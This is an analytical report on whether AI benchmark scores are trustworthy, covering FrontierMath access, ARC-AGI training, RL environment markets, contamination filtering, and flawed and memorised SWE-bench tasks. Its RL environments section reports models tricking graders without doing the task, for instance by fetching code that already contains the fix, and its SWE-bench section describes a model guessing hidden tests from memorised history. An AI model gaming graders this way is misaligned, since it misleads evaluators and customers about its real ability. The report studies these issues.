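Google's test of a mathematics system in 2026 reduced this worry but didn't remove it. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch staff entered the Tier 4 problems into the system and collected the answers themselves, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's workspaces. Google never had the solutions, but readers still have to trust that nobody there looked at the problems or workspaces. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, but it had no limit on tokens or model calls, so this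 result isn't comparable with Epoch's usual scores.

Epoch promised in January 2025 to be more open about sponsorship, and it has since disclosed several of its funders. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to an Epoch notice reposted on Lightnews, the UK government's AI Security Institute pays for Epoch's evaluation work. Epoch also disclosed that xAI had paid it and provided computing credits to test Grok 4. Epoch said that it had kept full editorial control, and the result was unfavorable to xAI. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, in a run where technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems.

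Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the newest part of the family, a set of unsolved research problems launched in July 2026, belongs to Epoch alone. Epoch sells anyone access to the verifiers, which are computer programs that check whether a proposed solution works. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. Nobody knows the solutions, so OpenAI can't have bought them, but it can check its own attempts as often as it likes, which a competitor without the verifiers can't do as easily. A separate collection of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős relies on Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

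### What the held-out results can detect

If access helps OpenAI, its models should do better on the problems it can see than on those Epoch holds out, provided the two groups are equally hard. Epoch has published enough data to make this comparison for three models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5 Pro, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives those for GPT-5.2 Pro.

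| Model | Problems | Solved, solutions open to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but Epoch reports that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap is statistically significant.

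How much reassurance this gives depends on how big an advantage the comparison could have revealed. If a model has the same ability p on both groups, with n₁ problems open to OpenAI and n₂ held out, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level when it is larger than about 1.96 standard errors. The true advantage has to be about 2.8 standard errors for there to be an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

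| Problems | Assumed score | Smallest significant difference | Advantage detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (237 and 53) | 10% | 9 points | 13 points |
| Tiers 1–3 (237 and 53) | 50% | 15 points | 21 points |
| Tier 4 (28 and 20) | 40% | 28 points | 40 points |

These tests can detect only large advantages. On Tier 4, access would have to raise a score from 40% to 80% before Epoch could expect to notice the effect. At the released o3's score of 10%, the smallest advantage Epoch could reliably detect on Tiers 1–3 is 13 points, which is more than the model's entire score. To detect a 5-point advantage at a score of 50%, Epoch would need around 1,600 problems in each group, but FrontierMath has never had more than 350 in total.

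GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the Tiers 1–3 problems that were not held out than on the 53 that were, but the 95% range runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the others. The results are compatible with no advantage for OpenAI or a very large one. OpenAI could also read the statements of the held-out problems, so some of any advantage might raise the scores on both groups and not appear in the difference.

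The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier for models than the 28 that OpenAI had seen, which could hide a real advantage from access to those 28. GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the held-out problems, and chance would produce a gap at least as unlikely only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Access can't have made the model worse on the problems OpenAI had seen, so a difference in difficulty may explain the gap.

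Epoch could check this by splitting the scores of Claude or Gemini in the same way. Anthropic and Google have no access to either group of problems, so their models' scores would show how the groups differ in difficulty. This would make any extra advantage for OpenAI's models on the 28 problems easier to see. Epoch's posts on the three GPT models don't include this comparison.

A model can't solve a new variation of a problem just by memorising the original answer. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. This is only one problem, but it is more direct evidence of ability than a benchmark score one point higher.

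Holding problems out also doesn't prevent shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows web searches, so this was within the rules, but the model got credit for something other than what the author meant to test.

### The 2026 correction and Astra's score

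In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. On 12 June it released a corrected version that it says addresses errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43, of which 2 are public.

The earlier scores, including both of o3's, came from the uncorrected problems. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the errors probably held scores down. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.

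The errors also provide a way to test for memorisation. A model that had learned the old answer key would tend to repeat the key's mistakes, and would lose points once Epoch fixed them. Scores generally rose instead, which gives no sign of memorisation, but some of the errors were in the problem statements, where this test wouldn't work. A more convincing test would be to count how often each model had given an official answer that later turned out to be wrong.

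Anthropic, which didn't have OpenAI's access to the problems, soon took the lead on the corrected Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Anthropic's model and about 75% for OpenAI's, both with Epoch's standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. This shows that a developer can do well without seeing the problems, but it is weaker evidence about December 2024, when no other company's model had come close to o3's score.

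GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98% in its opening paragraph. That score corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 unpublished problems. OpenAI's table doesn't report the held-out problems separately, but with only one miss in the whole tier, the model missed at most one of them.

Epoch originally held out 20 Tier 4 problems, and the correction removed 7 unpublished ones. Even if all 7 came from the held-out group, 13 would remain. Astra made at most one mistake, so it solved at least 12 of those 13, or 92%. This assumes that Epoch gave OpenAI no further problems during the correction. On its page for the corrected version, Epoch says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset", and refers readers to a separate statement for the details. If OpenAI received no further problems, Astra could solve nearly all of the problems that OpenAI had never received, and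 OpenAI's access to the others can explain very little of Astra's score.

Its lead over Anthropic is harder to judge. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41, so the lead is four problems. OpenAI had the solutions to at least 21 of the 41. Access could account for the whole lead only if most of Fable's five failures are among the problems that OpenAI could see, which Epoch has the data to check.

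## How do developers train models towards a benchmark?

OpenAI promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems themselves. Developers do most of their preparation for a benchmark without using its test problems, and benchmark owners invite some of this preparation.

A developer can target a benchmark at any stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes successful approaches more likely.

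### Using the published training tasks

ARC-AGI-1 comes with 400 public training tasks. Chollet and colleagues say these are meant to show solvers the format and the basic concepts behind the puzzles, such as objects and simple arithmetic. A model that trains on them learns how a coloured grid looks as text, how to write an answer, and what kinds of rule the designers favour. It doesn't learn the answer to any test puzzle, because every puzzle is supposed to have its own rule.

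According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI said that it had trained the version of o3 it presented in December 2024 on 300 tasks, or 75% of the ARC-AGI public training set, and gave no further details. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned". It had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much of o3's 75.7% score on the semi-private tasks was due to ARC data.

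ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include the benchmark's 400 public evaluation tasks as well as its 400 public training tasks. If OpenAI had trained on 75% of all 800, at least 200 would have been evaluation tasks, and o3's score on the public evaluation set would mean little. Its semi-private score would be unaffected. The later wording is probably loose shorthand for the December wording, which is more specific.

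A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, objected that training o3 for the test defeated its purpose, which was to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. The post argued against comparing o3's score with those of other language models, which had not had this training. It also said that most of o3's score probably came from the training, reasoning that if o3 had done equally well without it, OpenAI would surely have published that result.

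Commenters replied that a public training set is meant to be trained on. Earlier winners of ARC competitions had trained on ARC puzzles alone, and nobody had complained. One commenter added that people also need to see a few examples before they can do most valuable jobs. The post's author withdrew the accusation of cheating but still said the comparison was misleading.

OpenAI followed the rules, and the "tuned" label disclosed the training. The point about comparisons is still a good one, because scores with and without training on ARC tasks measure different things. The suspicion about the missing result is weaker, because OpenAI may never have had an otherwise identical o3 trained without those tasks.

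OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the o3 released to customers in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI. This model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, 35 and 23 points below the earlier o3. The drop doesn't measure the effect of direct training, because the model and the computing available to it had also changed, as with the FrontierMath scores.

A forum comment, *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, describes OpenAI's account as puzzling. OpenAI described the ARC tasks as a tiny fraction of o3's training data, yet it is hard to remove what a model has learned. The company might have returned to a checkpoint from before the ARC training, or trained the released model separately.

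OpenAI was not the only company interested in the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that several large corporate labs had started working on ARC-AGI internally, though it doesn't name them.

### Generating similar tasks

Three hundred puzzles is a small training set, but developers can write a program or ask a model to produce more puzzles with known solutions. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC competition, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Competitors also create variants of existing puzzles, for example by rotating or recolouring the grids. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* criticised the 2024 entries for this, partly on the grounds that an intelligent system should need little computation to solve a new task.

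With this kind of practice, a system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 using skills that are almost entirely specific to ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and no general pretraining. It can't read a sentence, but it solves 45% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which is in the same range as the released o3. It solves only 8% of tasks on ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but uses harder rules.

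Training on problems that resemble a benchmark's is hard for outsiders to detect. The training data contains none of the actual test problems, so a search for copied text finds nothing. The best clue is a large drop in the model's score when someone changes the format of the problems but keeps the difficulty the same.

### ARC Prize's contamination argument

Chollet and colleagues believe that something similar is happening with the leading commercial models. They argue that a reasoning model can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from its training data, provided the data covers the same general area. ARC's private puzzles resemble its public ones, and there is plenty of public ARC material to train on. A model can therefore do well on the private puzzles partly because it was trained on that material. They call this "knowledge overfitting" and describe it as a new form of contamination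 that doesn't require any test problems to be in the training data.

Their main evidence is a line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives an ARC grid as rows of digits, and the colours exist only in the pictures that ARC shows to people. ARC Prize's test software contains no mention of ARC or colours. Yet the model wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". Both are the correct ARC colours for those digits.

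The model had almost certainly learned about ARC during training. But ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, and people have posted pictures, code and discussions of it since then. A model trained on ordinary web pages could learn the colour scheme without its developer targeting the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the overfitting is accidental or intentional.

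The excerpt also doesn't show that knowing ARC raised Gemini's score, since someone who knows that 3 means green still has to find the puzzle's rule. The report says it can't measure the size of the effect, and the excerpt comes from only one model. The report doesn't include an experiment to test the claim, but ARC Prize could run one by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, which would leave each puzzle's logic intact. A sharp drop in Gemini's score would show that familiarity with the format had been helping.

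More broadly, the report claims that AI reasoning depends on how well a model's knowledge covers an area. It cites successes on ARC-AGI-2, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and in competitive programming. But successes in well-covered areas can't show that coverage is the limit without evidence that the same models fail on equally difficult tasks in areas they know little about.

ARC-AGI-3 was partly an attempt to provide such tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have built a model that is better at learning new games or trained the model on similar games.

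### Buying and building RL environments

An RL environment is a simulated workplace where a model can practise. It might be a copy of a codebase, a spreadsheet program or a travel website, together with tasks and an automatic grader. One common type has nearly the same form as SWE-bench, except that the model earns a reward when the tests pass.

Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, gathered information from 18 people, most of them unnamed, at environment startups and at large and small AI developers. The interviewees explained that tasks have to match the model's current ability. A common RL method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces whatever the better ones did. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested retiring a task once the model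 solves it about 70% of the time.

The model learns whatever the grader rewards. One interviewee pointed out that a grader that only runs tests can't distinguish a clean fix from an ugly one that passes. Interviewees worried more about models that trick the grader without doing the task, for instance by looking up a later version of the code that contains the fix.

Job advertisements from xAI and Anthropic show that developers build environments themselves. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told reporters that all the big labs do so and are also looking at outside suppliers, according to Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies*. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the builders, and reported that the startup Mechanize was working with Anthropic.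 The venture capital firm Mayfield announced in its newsletter that it and Wing VC had put $40 million into the environment startup Bespoke Labs.

The evidence for how much developers pay is much less solid.

| Item | Reported sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's possible spending over one year | More than $1 billion | The Information, September 2025, on internal discussions |
| Typical contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Anonymous interviewees |
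| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several anonymous interviewees |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | The research firm SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One anonymous interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two anonymous founders |

Many articles repeat the $1 billion figure, but they all rely on The Information's report, which described a discussion, not a purchase. The task prices are somewhat better supported because several people gave the same range.

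At those prices, copying the form of a benchmark is cheap. A practice set of 500 tasks, the same number as in SWE-bench Verified, would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which could fit within a single quarterly contract. Even at $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, though in practice some of the money would go towards environments.

Some products are openly based on named benchmarks. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Dataconomy describes the hub as aimed at smaller developers, so the bounties are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic do. Barber and Denain compare one of the standard coding products to SWE-bench Verified. Neither they nor the press reports identify a frontier developer that ordered a copy of a particular benchmark.

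Practice tasks can also resemble benchmarks without anyone copying, because the same people often make both. One startup employee estimated that customers wanted environments for RL 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. Another interviewee thought the best task writers were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Mercor, whose employees helped write the study of launch posts, now sells RL environments too.

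Both benchmarks and customer demand drive the market. Customers want models to fix bugs, and coding environments have started to include other tools programmers use, such as project trackers. Interviewees saw the fastest growth in office work like filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that developers favour tasks that are both valuable and easy to quantify. Favouring tasks that are easy to quantify gives developers a reason to train on ones that look like a benchmark.

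### Choosing data and checkpoints by score

A developer can also use benchmark scores to choose pretraining data. It trains small models on different selections of web text, tests them, and keeps the selection that produced the best-scoring model. Over many rounds, the data comes to suit the benchmarks, even if nobody intended it to.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study with authors from Apple, deliberately selected pretraining data that resembled benchmarks. The researchers compared 10 million web documents with more than 14,000 training examples from ten standard benchmarks, using a model that represents texts with similar content as nearby points. They scored each document by how close it was to any example. They then trained a simple classifier to predict these scores for the rest of the web collection, and by default kept the highest-scoring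 10% of the text.

A model trained on the selected data reached a given benchmark score with a little under half the computation needed with a strong existing data selection. The researchers used only the benchmarks' training examples and removed text that overlapped with the test questions, so this gain did not come from leaked answers. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples (about 0.5 on a scale where identical texts score 1), and an auditor of the data would have found ordinary web pages.

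The models aimed at the ten benchmarks did best on those benchmarks, but their broader abilities were somewhat weaker. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat those trained on the existing selections on the original ten. This suggests a varied set of targets produces more general ability than a narrow one. The advantage could be smaller at frontier scale, since the experiments used at most 10^22 operations of training compute, far less than a current frontier model, and the best filter became less strict as models grew.

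The mildest way to train towards a benchmark is to choose between finished checkpoints by their scores on it. This changes nothing in the training data, but it can raise the reported score through luck alone. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) found that signs of memorisation could explain only part of models' overfitting to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It suggested that developers might also have picked their final checkpoints by GSM8K score, or collected similar problems for training.

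### Training on the test, and filtering it out

If a model trains on the test problems, it can learn the answers without learning how to find them. This can happen unintentionally when a developer collects text from the web, which will include some benchmark material. People post the questions on websites, discuss the solutions and build new datasets from them. SWE-bench is particularly exposed because its solutions are on GitHub.

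The standard defence is to search the training data for matching text before training. The simplest method looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that appear in both the training data and the test. OpenAI described such a filter for GPT-3 in 2020, and the Apple study used the same approach.

Filtering training data by word matching misses a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine learning tasks, cites earlier research showing that a paraphrased test question can get past such a filter. A dataset derived from a benchmark can also get past it if the wording wasn't copied. No filter can catch what a developer learns by repeatedly testing on the same problems, because that information never passes through the training data.

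Newer filters also look for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for command-line work with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. The researchers searched for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and assessed whether tasks with different wording were the same. They compared only the problem statements, not the reference answers.

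A careful filter like this makes memorisation less likely, but it isn't meant to remove tasks that are merely similar to those in the benchmark. A command-line task that has the same form as a Terminal-Bench task but a different goal can stay in the training set.

Readers usually can't check how thoroughly a developer has filtered its training data. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that most language models had no public statistics on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Outsiders can't calculate the overlap without access to the data. If a developer filters carefully but publishes nothing about it, readers of its documentation can't distinguish it from one that doesn't filter at all.

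### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders who can't find out how much a model has practised for a test can try to give every model the same practice before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this method in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first published in 2024. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on its actual data. They don't consider it malpractice, but they are concerned that it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

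The method fine-tunes each model on the same examples of the task and then runs the benchmark. Models that have already trained on similar examples gain little from this, so other models catch up if they lacked only that training. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after the fine-tuning, old and new models followed the same trend between compute and score.

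*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the method more widely, to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, according to a summary by Zhang (2026), so two benchmarks disagreed on the order of roughly one pair in four. With the training, the benchmarks agreed more, and within a model family they agreed almost perfectly.

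The original method needs suitable practice examples, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of examples can greatly affect the score. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found that one model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the fine-tuning data.

Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example with RL, which teaches it the format. It then attempts each of the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. If one example can teach a model a format, OpenAI's remark that ARC tasks were only a tiny fraction of o3's training data is not very reassuring.

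Wang and Heckel gave the same additional training to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Before this training, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average than the original model. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. That model was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, which may have given it abilities that the others lacked.

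They conclude that much of the original gap came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That is plausible, but the practice is itself a form of RL, so it may have improved the base model's reasoning. Scores on held-out questions were nearly the same as on the questions used for practice, so memorisation of particular questions is an unlikely explanation. However, this result can't distinguish familiarity with the format from a real improvement in mathematics.

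Lack of practice can also make a model look worse than it is. On a test of clinical decisions, Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to that of human doctors after the same procedure. Some of the points a developer gains by training towards a benchmark may therefore reflect ability the model already had.

A customer who will use a model without training it further may still care more about the ordinary score, and Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is useful for that purpose. The method also requires the tester to train the model. Wang and Heckel's experiments used models whose weights anyone can download, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their flagship models, so outsiders can't run the same experiments on the models behind most headline scores.

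## What did rising SWE-bench scores measure?

The best reported SWE-bench score rose from 1.96% in 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. Models became much better at repairing software in that time, but better harnesses and an easier set of tasks also raised the scores, and some of the later gains probably came from models having memorized how people fixed the same bugs. Outsiders can't retrain closed models, but the benchmark is public, and several groups have checked its tasks, reference solutions and grading tests for faults.

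### Where the tests came from

Jimenez and colleagues designed SWE-bench to need very little human work. They used each project's own tests to choose the tasks and grade the answers. The reference solutions are fairly short, averaging 32.8 edited lines across 1.7 files.

The weakness of this method is that programmers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's solutions. A test may call a new function by the name the programmer gave it, so a model that never sees the tests can solve the problem correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

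Unfair tests were a particular concern for OpenAI in 2024 because it used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous abilities, to help judge how well a model could work on its own. Such tests would make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it was. The programmers that OpenAI hired flagged tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed, and issue reports that left out too much in 38.3%. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team dropped those tasks to make SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers estimated that an experienced programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 remaining tasks, and more than an hour for only 45.

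### From 2% to 94%

| Date | System | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Best system on the public leaderboard | Original | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 65% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |

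When Claude 2 was tested on SWE-bench, it couldn't open files or run code. A search program chose files for it, and it had to write the whole edit in one attempt. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose to 4.8%. Later harnesses let a model explore the codebase, run its code and try again. These harnesses could be simple. The SWE-bench team reached 65% with mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python.

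Developers' scores on Verified were also hard to compare. Some tasks don't run reliably on every computer system, and developers left out different ones. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, while Epoch uses 484. Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500. The omissions probably made little difference, since Epoch calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points. But a model that scored 75% on 477 tasks would score 71.5% on all 500 if it failed every omitted task. That drop is larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than a point.

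Harnesses had a larger effect. Epoch upgraded its harness in February 2026, and scores rose so much that it now leaves all earlier results out of its main chart. The number of attempts varied too. Anthropic averaged five trials to get the 93.9%. The main SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple systems with ones that make several attempts and review them. The leaderboard's maintainers also run a separate comparison in which every model gets the same basic tools.

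### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and a second team checked every issue they flagged.

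OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue report didn't mention. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the report didn't ask for. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue. A solution that does the same job under another name fails at this import, before the tests can check its behavior.

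The example of a wide test concerns a sympy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original programmer fixed three reported problems in one change, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that one and failed on the other two.

Of the 138 tasks on which o3 had struggled, 82 (59.4%) were flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported that percentage as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, still well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5–10%. All 82 had passed the programmers' review in 2024.

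The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those tasks could have unfair tests that o3 passed because it had memorized the original fix, which passes however narrow the test is.

### Why scores above 84% need explaining

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. No model had passed that level when OpenAI published its audit. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 other tasks, it must also have solved about 52 of the 82 flawed ones, or 63%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had been using SWE-bench scores to estimate how long a task models could handle. The commenter had expected scores to level off well below 100% and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible.

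But a flawed test doesn't reject every correct solution. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, so o3 may have solved some of them sometimes. A good programmer who studies how pylint names its functions might well choose the name get_annotation, and one who fixes a bug thoroughly might also fix neighbouring bugs. A stronger model should do both more often. A score above 84% therefore warrants scrutiny, but it could come from skill, luck or memorization.

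### Evidence of memorised fixes

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which first led the company to suspect that the model was relying on memory. One task came from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added edit_only around version 4.1 and included a guess that the hidden tests would check for it. A programmer who uses Django every day might also know this, but knowing the history of a famous project won't help a customer fix a new bug in a private codebase.

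OpenAI then built an automated probe to look for memorised material in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The probe gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, tests and reference fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw details of the task from the tested model, and could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the tested model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions, and OpenAI's staff reviewed those cases before publishing examples.

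All three models reproduced some benchmark material. Given part of one sentence from a Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact lines the original programmer had added. Gemini received only a task number and returned details of the description and the fix, including a corrected pattern for checking usernames.

The published example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. When OpenAI asked it about a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, it quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines, so they were already in the code a model is given when it takes the test. The example shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but remembering those lines would give it little advantage on the task.

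The probe can't show that any developer trained on SWE-bench deliberately, because deliberate and accidental training would give the same result. The projects are public, many developers train on public code, and later versions of Django contain the fixes, so a model could learn those fixes without its developer downloading the benchmark.

OpenAI also didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't say how much more likely, so nobody can calculate how many points recall added to their scores. When Jimenez and colleagues compared older and newer tasks in 2023, most models did about equally well on both, but scores were below 5%, so any advantage on older tasks would have been small.

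Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation on Mythos Preview's scores. According to a third-party summary of its system card, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the reference fix and estimate the probability that Mythos had memorised it. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. According to Section 6 of the summary, Mythos's gains remained after Anthropic removed suspicious solutions, at every threshold it tried.

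This is reasonable evidence that Mythos didn't get its lead by copying whole fixes. It's less convincing for the flawed tasks, where a model may need to remember only one name. If Mythos had recalled get_annotation and written the rest itself, its solution might look like ordinary competent work. Anthropic also used its own model to judge Mythos, and the company wanted a particular answer.

### The replacement

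OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) had described the benchmark as "contamination-resistant" and closer to professional work. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, and the reference solutions for its public tasks are about three times as long as those in the original SWE-bench.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes two defences against memorisation. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale hoped this would discourage AI developers from training on the projects' code. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private startup codebases, and Scale holds back a further 858 from open-source projects. To deal with narrow tests, Scale's staff wrote requirements for each task, including function names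 where the tests needed them.

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches Scale's first result for GPT-5, but Scale's leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%. Looser limits are the most likely reason for the higher score, since Scale runs most models on the leaderboard with up to 250 turns and no spending cap but gave some entries 50 turns and a cap. About a third of the 57-point rise could therefore have happened without any new model.

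Outside tests support some of the developers' figures on Pro. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4 using Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Scale ran the same model with a different harness and got 59.1%, close to the 57.7% that OpenAI reported.

One day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks. The audit, done at least partly with Claude, found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. For example, one task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address. Another task's tests require incorrect behaviour because they come from a version of the project that still had the bug. Another criticism in the post is that Scale's added requirements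 often go well beyond what the tests need. A commenter later reported auditing the full set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had raised this with the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

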